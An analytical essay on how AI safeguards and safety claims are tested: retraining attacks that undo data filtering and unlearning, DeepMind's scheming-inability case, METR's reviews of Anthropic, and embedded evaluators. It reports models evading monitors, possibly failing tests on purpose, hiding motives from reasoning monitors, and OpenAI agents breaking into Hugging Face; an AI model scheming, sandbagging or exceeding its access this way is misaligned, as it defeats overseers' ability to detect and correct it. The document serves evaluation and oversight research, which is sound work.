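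In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report the opposite trend in the amount of data needed. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained language models of four sizes, from 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. After filtering alone, the smallest model needed about 130,000 tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model, and the largest needed about 100,000. An important difference between the two experiments is that Maiwald and colleagues gave every size the same amount of original training, while Glarou and Jaggi gave larger models more.

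They mainly wanted to find a stronger method than filtering. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text, as a filter would. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they used part of the removed text to take one step in the opposite direction, which made the model worse at predicting medical documents. The largest model needed 2.09 million tokens to recover, about 20 times as many as after filtering alone, while the smallest needed only three times as many. General performance barely suffered, but the largest model lost more of its ability in biology, the neighbouring subject, than it did through filtering alone.

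Rathi and Radford tried to improve on filtering by removing single tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. When Glarou and Jaggi applied this technique to their largest model, it roughly doubled the number of tokens needed to recover the removed capability.

The factor of 20 is less impressive when converted into money. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so recovering the removed capability in Glarou and Jaggi's largest model would cost around 4 cents at the rates in the protein study. The table gives similar rough estimates for the other experiments. These estimates cover only computing.

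| Safeguard | Who tested it | Model size | Retraining and result | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning, most methods | Che and colleagues, including two of the inventors | 8 billion | At most 16 steps and 128 examples, most of the effect gone | Under $1 |
| Filtering, biology papers | O'Brien and colleagues, its builders | 6.9 billion | 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, models still resistant | About $50 |
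| Filtering, viral proteins | Maiwald and colleagues, its builders | 3 billion | Up to 1.4 billion tokens, full recovery | $47 to $79 |
| Filtering, medicine | Glarou and Jaggi, its builders | 1.03 billion | 100,000 tokens, full recovery on medical text | Under 1 cent |
| Filtering with added suppression, medicine | Glarou and Jaggi, its builders | 1.03 billion | 2.09 million tokens, full recovery on medical text | About 4 cents |

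The measure of recovery seems to matter even more than the method. Filtering lasted for 305 million tokens in one experiment and 100,000 in another. The smaller model and the different filter may explain part of the difference, but the teams also measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens until the model could predict medical prose, while O'Brien and colleagues tested factual knowledge. A model may learn the vocabulary and style of medical prose long before it learns the facts. In longer attacks by Glarou and Jaggi, the suppressed models remained worse on medical questions than the models with filtering alone, even after catching up with them at predicting text. A developer could make the same safeguard look strong or weak by choosing the measure, without falsifying any results.

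Deletable parameters have had less testing of this kind. Shilov and colleagues train a model to store a dangerous subject in a reserved region, then delete that region. They reported that their model needed about seven times as many retraining steps as one treated with RMU, but RMU is a weak comparison given the results above. Like Glarou and Jaggi, they tested their own method. Independent tests would be especially useful here, because the claim depends on whether some of the knowledge was stored outside the deleted region, and inventors may design their attacks around the same assumptions as their method.

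### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI went further than Meta by attacking its own open-weight model before publishing it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The researchers let the biology version browse the web, so the test combined retraining with outside information. That combination had beaten every defence in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment. The retrained model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its own "High" danger threshold. OpenAI cited this result in deciding to release gpt-oss.

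This was mainly a test of whether the model lacked a dangerous capability. OpenAI had to show only that the model stayed below a threshold when somebody tried hard to make it dangerous, not that a particular method had removed its knowledge of a particular subject. A regulator cares most about that result, but can learn little from it about whether any filtering worked. O'Brien and colleagues complain that leading developers who mention filtering give no precise details of what they removed or how they checked it.

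OpenAI was well placed to test the model because it knew the model, had experience with the training methods behind its strongest systems, and could spend more on the attack than a university laboratory could. But it also wanted to release the model, and it chose how hard to attack it and set the threshold for judging the result. The company asked outside experts to review its method, but they could not tell whether it had done the retraining well unless they repeated it themselves. After the release, anyone with enough computing power could repeat the retraining, but it was too late to affect the decision.

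### AISI as researcher and tester

The UK AI Security Institute helped produce much of this evidence. Seven of the ten co-authors on O'Brien and colleagues' filtering study worked there, as did seven of the twelve on the protein study. Two of the institute's researchers on the filtering study, Robert Kirk and Yarin Gal, had also worked with Che on the unlearning tests. The institute also tests commercial models before release. If a developer asks it to confirm that a filter works, it will be judging a kind of safeguard that its own staff helped develop.

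AISI earns nothing when a model passes, so it is in a better position than an auditor paid by the factory it audits. But researchers can become attached to a method, and an institute that has described filtering as a "promising layer of defense" may find it embarrassing to report that filtering failed. France's nuclear institute IRSN had a comparable difficulty with the accident code it shared with industry.

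The protein study is the best evidence that AISI can publish findings that undercut its own work. It calls filtering "not durable" against retraining on modest resources, and its cost estimate of less than $100 makes the earlier result from AISI researchers far less reassuring. No AISI researcher appears on both papers, so one group at the institute in effect corrected another's emphasis. This is only one case, and the researchers risked little, because a surprising negative result makes a good paper. The institute would risk more by failing the flagship model of a company whose cooperation it depends on.

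A harder problem is that AISI may make the same errors as the developers it checks. A developer could copy O'Brien and colleagues' published filter, retraining settings and questions. If AISI then ran its usual attack, both would miss the same things, even if AISI was honest. To catch them, AISI would need a different attack, different questions or a different laboratory.

AISI has already kept part of a test separate in the study by Che and colleagues, where its staff attacked the unlearned models with a proprietary prompting method that they did not share with their co-authors. The co-authors' retraining attacks brought out at least as much of the removed capability as the secret prompts did on 60 of the 65 models, while the secret prompts brought out more on the other five. A laboratory with full access to a model can therefore get a fairly cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt would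 reveal, even without the state's secret methods.

Keeping AISI's researchers away from work on safeguards to protect its independence would be a mistake. Casper helped lead the tests that undid unlearning before he attacked the filtered models, and that experience probably made the later attacks stronger. Both filtering studies also used Britain's publicly funded Isambard computers, and few independent laboratories could afford to train whole families of models from scratch for comparison. A more practical rule would bar staff who helped develop a safeguard from deciding whether a company's version of it works.

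Outsiders can check the filtering study by O'Brien and colleagues much more easily than the one by Maiwald and colleagues, because O'Brien's team published its models and code. Maiwald's team described its procedure in detail but withheld the models, the filtered data and the retraining code because of the danger of misuse. Anyone who doubts the $79 figure would have to train the models again, at far greater expense.

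## Outside reviews of written inability cases

Outsiders who cannot afford to retrain a model can still review the developer's written argument that it is safe, which requires no specialised chips or handling of dangerous material. Researchers have published detailed reviews of such arguments for models from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Both companies relied mainly on tests, surveys and experience with earlier models, and neither claimed to have removed a dangerous ability by design. The reviews still show that a careful reader can find a lot, though this depends heavily on what the developer shares.

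### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the skill to cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. They did not try to prove that the model had good goals.

The argument depends on two abilities. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running, together with the ability to use that knowledge. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), who reviewed the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, divide it into two claims:

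1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two.

If both claims are true, the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind offered evidence that both abilities were missing, so the argument seems to have a backup. If the tests were wrong about stealth, the lack of awareness would still be enough.

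DeepMind supported the first claim by comparing the model to an employee. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled staff from sabotaging their companies, so a model under similar oversight would need to be just as skilled to succeed. For situational awareness, it cited two earlier papers as expert consensus.

The evidence for the second claim came from five tests of stealth and eleven of awareness. In one stealth test, the model had to tamper with something and cover its tracks. In another, it had to word forbidden content so that an automatic monitor missed it. In most of the awareness tests, the model had to realise that it could finish its task only by changing a configuration file. Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on the hardest stealth tests and did not reliably pass the awareness tests.

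### What the reviewers found

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the argument for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Phuong explained the main claim to them before they started, and DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise they worked from published documents, and they did not test the model.

The review used Assurance 2.0, a method for writing and checking safety cases. The writer of a case breaks its main claim into smaller claims, supports those with evidence, and must explain at each step why the smaller claims or the evidence are enough. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong. The case is complete only when the writer has answered each defeater, or has estimated the remaining risk and justified accepting it. Robin Bloomfield, who devised the method with John Rushby, co-wrote the review,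 so its favourable assessment of the method is not independent.

Barrett and colleagues found that DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so they had to choose their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. DeepMind had not described the system either, so the argument might cover only the language model, or also the tools, memory and monitoring software around it. The reviewers drew up their own description with eleven components and concluded that DeepMind's tests covered just one, the language model. The other components could make up for abilities the model lacks. For example, a document in the prompt could provide information about where the model is running, and the surrounding software could link harmless-looking steps into a harmful sequence.

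DeepMind also did not say whether "internal deployment", the setting its argument covered, meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It expected the argument to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months, but did not say what test result or change to the model would invalidate it sooner. Meanwhile, the company had commercial reasons to improve its models' planning and understanding of people, both of which would also help a model to scheme.

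The reviewers challenged the comparison with employees by pointing to accidents that required no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

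These examples weaken DeepMind's premise without refuting it. Knight Capital's loss was less than half the $1 billion in the reviewers' own definition. The losses CrowdStrike caused exceeded that figure, but DeepMind has elsewhere described severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity", and could argue that crashed computers fall short of that. A scheming model would also have to get a harmful change past its overseers on purpose. But the CrowdStrike case suggests that this might take much less stealth than a top human saboteur has, because a change that looks like an ordinary update can get through.

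A more damaging objection is that either ability might be enough to do harm without the other. Barrett and colleagues argue that a stealthy model could do harm if its prompt supplied the information it lacked, and that an aware model without stealth could persuade staff to relax their oversight. DeepMind would then have to show that both abilities are missing, and an error about either one would undermine its argument. Suppose DeepMind is 90 per cent sure that each ability is absent, and that its possible errors are independent. It can then be 99 per cent sure that at least one is absent, but only 81 per cent sure that both are.

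The reviewers also asked whether the model's failures were more likely if DeepMind's claims were true than if they were false. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly at these tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. Nine of the eleven awareness tests relied on the same configuration-file problem, so the reviewers treated the eleven as about three distinct tests. They found only two of the five stealth tests informative. Two others were weak evidence against DeepMind's claims, including one in which models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56 per cent of the time without detection. A sufficiently aware model might also have failed on purpose. DeepMind acknowledged this but, according to the reviewers, did nothing to rule it out.

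DeepMind could fairly reply that it had admitted many of these problems, since Barrett and colleagues credit it with having already noted ten of the 20 defeaters they list. They also judged the argument as if it supported a decision to deploy the model, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it that way. If the argument was exploratory research, the missing risk targets and hazard records are a less serious fault. The reviewers praise DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument and say that the gaps reflect the state of the field. Their paper reports no comments from DeepMind on the draft.

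The team noticed many of the problems on first reading. With closer contact, they say, they could have rejected the argument early and asked for the missing documents before going further. Instead they spent part of their time writing their own versions. They recommend that developers give reviewers:

- the decision that the argument is meant to support, and the evidence that would overturn it
- the exact version of the model, with the tools, monitors and human overseers around it
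- who will use the system, for what tasks and with what access
- the full design of each test, including the prompts, how the developer chose the pass mark, and any precautions against deliberate failure
- the changes that would make the argument invalid, such as an update to the model

If some of this is confidential, they want the developer to say that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. Ideally, reviewers would also run their own tests.

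### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR saw much more when it reviewed three of Anthropic's arguments. It completed all three reviews before it began working inside developers in autumn 2026. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) cover sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that a model could automate scientific research.

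| Review | Anthropic's claim | Unpublished material METR saw | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Full report, internal review, answers to a checklist and further questions | Agreed, but found some of the reasoning overconfident |
| March 2026 | Very low risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Five redacted passages, draft internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak |
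| May 2026 | Very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research | Survey questions, summaries of follow-up conversations, some internal monitoring results | Agreed, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate |

The private answers exposed mistakes that no reader of the public reports could have found. In 2025 METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about the model. One was about the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers, which monitors check for signs of bad intent. If training penalises what a model writes there, the model may learn to leave out its real motives. Anthropic first replied that such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

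Another mistake involved a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, the company's main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five people at first said this was likely or already possible. Anthropic questioned them again and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. In March, METR wrote that all five had changed their answers. By its next review, METR had learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR called Anthropic's published statement inaccurate and expected the company to correct it.

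The survey would have been weak evidence even if it had been reported accurately. Its lowest option was "<50%", so respondents who put the probability at 40 per cent had to give the same answer as those who put it near zero. METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the company's original report. It agreed because of its own tests, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

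METR was most doubtful about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's assessment. This is an inability claim much like DeepMind's. METR expected the model to recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial, and marked its view of the claim as "uncertain". Its preliminary results also suggested that an earlier model, Opus 4.5, could sometimes evade monitoring when its written reasoning was switched off. METR got those results by testing models and could not have got them from Anthropic's documents.

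METR still had to trust much of what Anthropic told it. In 2025 it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective compute had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to the checklist, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers.

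Anthropic could have vetoed publication of either 2026 review but did not. It had also let METR say publicly that the reviews were under way, so outsiders would probably have noticed if one had never appeared. METR rephrased one minor point for confidentiality at Anthropic's request, and wants future agreements to limit developers to redactions.

Outside review also remains optional. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, may request an outside review of the company's risk reports but had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risk from Claude Mythos 5.1, urged the company to develop new tests and conduct independent risk assessments with third parties.

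### Reviewing a claim that rests on design

A reviewer who only reads documents can show that a developer's evidence is weak, but cannot find a capability that the developer's tests missed. Barrett and colleagues did not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could scheme, and say they were not trying to. In the formula for null reports, such a review changes the estimate of q, the chance that a test would find the capability. If it persuades a regulator that q was 0.3 rather than 0.8, the 92 per cent confidence in the earlier example falls to 77 per cent. Somebody would then have to run a better test or find another kind of evidence to raise it again.

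Barrett and colleagues criticised DeepMind for relying almost entirely on tests of behaviour. If a model was designed to lack a capability, records of what went into its training can provide separate evidence, which the model cannot change by failing a test on purpose. METR suggested that Anthropic consider removing discussions of scheming strategies from its training data, so that a model would have to work them out itself. METR said only that this might make sabotage harder. O'Brien and colleagues' doubts about filtering out general tendencies are also a reason for caution.

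For the filtered 7-billion-parameter model, a reviewer would need several things that DeepMind's reviewers had no reason to request:

- the word list and classifier, with random samples of the documents they kept and removed, so that biologists can estimate how much dangerous text got through
- a list of all later training data, including text written by other AI models, which could put the removed knowledge back
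- the training records of the unfiltered comparison model
- the settings, costs and results of every retraining run, with and without biology papers in the prompt, including any that restored the knowledge
- a digital fingerprint of the exact file the developer wants to publish

One question on METR's checklist would also need to change. METR asked Anthropic to confirm that it had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce certain capabilities, since this could make test results misleading. The developer of the filtered model reduced a capability on purpose, so it would have to explain exactly what it did and give evidence that it had removed the knowledge, not just lowered the test scores.

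Much of this material would be confidential. In 2025, Anthropic redacted technical details of how it filters training data, and METR accepted that publishing them could help competitors or people seeking to misuse the model. Those details were secondary in a report on sabotage, but they would be the main evidence for the filtered model. The reviewer would need to see them privately, and the public would have to rely on the reviewer's account.

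Even complete records of a training run cannot prove that the run produced the file the developer plans to publish. To check that, a reviewer would need access to the developer's systems. Retraining the file would test the claim that matters most to a regulator, which is how much it costs to bring the knowledge back, but it would not show where the file came from.

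## Independent evaluators working inside developers

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside evaluators work inside the companies, with access to internal systems and staff. These *embedded evaluators* can in principle check things that no document can prove, such as whether a training run produced the file a developer plans to publish. How much they can check in practice depends on the terms of access, which differ widely.

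### Short tests of finished models

Before then, outside testers usually saw a nearly finished model for a few days or weeks. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI let it remotely query the final model and a version without guardrails, and read the model's unedited reasoning. OpenAI also sent setup instructions and updated answers to a METR questionnaire. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published text. This was still essentially black-box access, which is too little to check a data filter.

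METR has also tested a few models without any help from their developers. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists three such evaluations, all of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. Anyone can test an open-weight model this way, and the developer has no say over the report, but the testing can start only after the model is released.

In 2026 developers gave some outsiders longer access. METR lists two three-week exercises, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which visitors attacked the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. The visitors found new weaknesses in both exercises. OpenAI also allowed an investigation after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. According to Mother Jones, the three investigators were first given two days on site and eventually got six. They had so much material that they left much of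 the analysis to AI agents, which they admitted had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

Apollo Research argues that tests of the finished model will not be enough to detect scheming. It wants outsiders to carry out *training-run assessments*, which would examine intermediate versions of the model, records of its behaviour during training, the tasks and rewards the developer used, and how the developer responded to any warning signs. Apollo Research (2026) added in May that a deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts, so evaluators need access to the model's internal signals. Apollo intends to do training-run assessments itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But its point about models that recognise tests is sound, and METR had the same worry about Claude Opus 4.6.

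This argument matters less for the filtered 7-billion-parameter model, because a model that never learned virology has no such knowledge to conceal. Apollo's proposal also covers only post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into a product, whereas developers filter data before training begins. An assessor who followed the proposal would notice if post-training had reintroduced virology knowledge, but could miss a filter that had never worked properly.

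### What the evaluators asked for

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match him. Six days later the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter. Besides independence from the developer and protection against retaliation, its signatories asked for these conditions:

- Evaluators have full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest.
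- Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
- Evaluators publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access, and can speak directly to the company's board.
- The company can redact reports only within a time limit, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
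- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

Employees of METR, SecureBio and Transluce signed the letter in a personal capacity, and all three organisations later appeared in the companies' programmes. These signatories had an interest in good terms, but most of the others had less to gain. The demands also resemble what auditors in other industries already expect.

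Apollo's own principles give the evaluator a narrower task, which is to verify or falsify claims that the developer has stated. Its work at OpenAI follows this plan. As quoted by the newsletter thezvi, Apollo will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. The models have not attempted it during internal use.
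4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

A stated claim gives the evaluator something definite to disprove, and readers can see afterwards whether the evaluator succeeded. But a developer can leave its weakest point out of its list of claims. The Forum's broader access would let an evaluator find problems that nobody had thought to make a claim about. When a developer says it built a model without a dangerous capability, that claim is a reasonable place to start because it is already specific. The evaluator should still be free to add claims to test, for example that no later training data contained material on the removed subject.

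### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced its programme on 15 October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. It plans three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public. METR is in the top tier, which adds employee-like access.

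OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: Apollo, METR, Transluce (which studies how AI systems behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyses models' internal workings). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering model checkpoints (saved versions of a model), source code, training data and discussions with researchers, "based on what each evaluation needs". Each agreement covers much less than that full list.

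| Developer and evaluator | Models or weights | Training data | Staff | Duration | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Employee-like access, but not to model architecture | Not among the excluded categories | Encouraged to treat METR's team as colleagues | No end date announced | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | Review of one chapter of a risk report | Not announced | Not announced | Length of the review | Anthropic must approve |
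| Anthropic and Accenture's Faculty | Still being arranged | Still being arranged | Still being arranged | Still being arranged | More limited than METR's |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Selected models and checkpoints, some unreleased | Relevant data only | Pre-approved staff | Four months | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
| OpenAI and METR | Checkpoints from one training run | Records of that run | Not announced | Not announced | After redaction |
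| OpenAI and Transluce | Selected models, some unreleased | Alignment tests and results instead | Pre-approved researchers | Six weeks, perhaps eight more in 2027 | Nothing about internal-only models |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Model internals during training | Not announced | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Not announced | Will publish some findings |

METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest in the table. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic settled in advance which categories of information it may redact, and that it now withholds mainly customer data, legal advice and the models' architecture. Anthropic fears that the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other developers, but it says it will generally try to share it when the risk in question justifies this. The embedded team does not share its work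 with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

Leaks are a reasonable concern. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen an access key for public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is a more attractive target than one that visits a single developer for a week.

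Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, and admits the comparison is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that banks get whole teams of examiners and have decades of experience with them, whereas "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". But six people can examine one well-defined claim thoroughly. The small size of the team is a more serious problem if the company's public statements suggest that the evaluators have examined everything.

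### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access", but critics immediately said the November terms fell short. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report, Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the internal Slack messages in which staff discuss their work. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial.

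The restrictions on staff are a serious weakness, because the people who know about a problem are often not the ones management would choose to discuss it. At Boeing, an employee who acted for the FAA raised concerns with the company but not with the regulator. A worried OpenAI employee now has to decide whether to speak to an assessor with the company's knowledge. OpenAI has also just fired three safety researchers. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had improperly shared information during an outside safety collaboration. Other staff may have become more cautious, whether or not the firings were justified.

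Another clause bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. One argument for this rule is that an employee may be mistaken and the company should have a chance to check. But if an engineer told an assessor that a data filter was switched off for one batch of documents, the assessor would need OpenAI's confirmation or access to the training logs before publishing this. OpenAI can withhold material that it considers technically infeasible to share, a security risk or a trade secret.

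METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns from rewards, and may set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement, quoted by Mother Jones, that this is "less expansive" than the survey METR had proposed. METR had asked to study internal incidents and gave the attack on Hugging Face as an example. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still needs an agreement on scope. Mother Jones is not a neutral observer, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but here it is quoting OpenAI.

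OpenAI replied that it was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Its spokesperson told NPR that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation, that the company expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the access covered what was most important for checking relevant safety claims. This is a fair defence of a pilot programme, but it does not show that assessors have the employee-like access Altman pledged, and the Forum had published a set of minimum conditions two months earlier. OpenAI seems to have agreed to several useful investigations but not to have kept Altman's pledge so far.

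### Evaluators with other business

The Forum's letter says an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the developer. The six organisations involved in the seven arrangements meet this condition to varying degrees.

METR comes closest to independence. It says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for this work, and it reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. It can therefore risk offending a developer. But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it free use of their models, which it relies on for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A developer could withdraw that free use, along with the access METR needs for its work.

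SecureBio and Transluce also look acceptable. The Forum cites both, with METR, as early adopters of its AEF-1 standard. The reports on Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes mention no other dealings between these two and the companies they assess. A fee for the assessment itself would not break the rule as long as it did not depend on the result.

Apollo Research is harder to judge. It bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company. This rule covers staff investments, whereas the Forum's condition covers the organisation's contracts. Apollo also worked with OpenAI on a 2025 study of training meant to make models scheme less. Joint research is not necessarily commercial business, but Apollo will now assess whether OpenAI's training encourages scheming, and may find it awkward to criticise methods it helped to study.

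Accenture fails the condition on any natural reading. In December 2025 it announced a multi-year partnership with Anthropic to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude and help clients adopt it. Accenture would be assessing whether Claude is trustworthy while earning money when companies trust it. Faculty may be able to keep its evaluators apart from Accenture's consultants, but the Forum's rule applies to the evaluation organisation, and separating teams within one company is a weaker protection. Faculty's technical help could still be valuable if nobody presents it as an independent assessment.

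Goodfire's role is closer to contract work, as thezvi argues. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The newsletter also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. This suggests some independence, but the possibility of another offer gives Goodfire a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

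### What METR learned inside Anthropic

A METR report from November shows what an evaluator can find with deep access. METR spent from 12 August to 29 October at Anthropic, trying to find out whether the company was improving its models faster and how much of any acceleration came from using AI in its own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. Scripps News reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said publicly that the project began well before the company's embedded-evaluator programme and was separate from it. The project is therefore evidence about access of this depth, but it did not test the programme's terms.

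METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR's main measure, an index of test scores, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but called this guess very uncertain.

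Some of this information was available only inside the company. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's estimate was higher because it included unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these had finished training between July and October. The difference between 1.7 and METR's 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty, so the extra data was useful mainly for showing that the trend had continued in models that outsiders could not test.

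METR also compared what Anthropic told the public with what it had written privately. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company's public risk report in August said AI was making research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company put its central estimate just below 2 and said a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated from data in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public sentence was not exactly false, but it left out how close the company thought it was to the limit. A developer could likewise report that a filtered model stayed below a danger threshold without disclosing that the model nearly reached it.

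The comparison affected the risk assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but said the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, went further and said the threshold looked as if it had "already been crossed" (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

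Evaluators had to interpret interviews and internal surveys carefully. In informal polls, employees said that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because employees had given them little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. An outsider who had seen only a leaked poll might have taken it at face value.

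### What redaction cost

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic did not redact the highest-level conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

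The loss was greatest for METR's least certain conclusion. METR said it had seen no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months. It was not confident in this finding, and said its understanding of such bottlenecks had changed several times during the work. According to thezvi, Anthropic removed the analysis behind the finding, so outsiders with different expertise could not examine it and perhaps resolve some of METR's doubts.

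In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would be commercially damaging and would show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risk METR was studying. The argument has some force, but a company with a commercial reason for secrecy is badly placed to judge how dangerous publication would be. An independent reviewer, such as an official or an evaluator from another organisation, could read the full text and assess disputed redactions without making the redacted material public.

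METR's terms kept r, the reporting rate in the formula for null reports, high because Anthropic could not change the conclusions and METR could say when evidence was missing. But readers can't judge q, the chance of finding a problem, without knowing what the tester looked at, so when a report is redacted, the public has to trust the evaluator's skill as well as its honesty.

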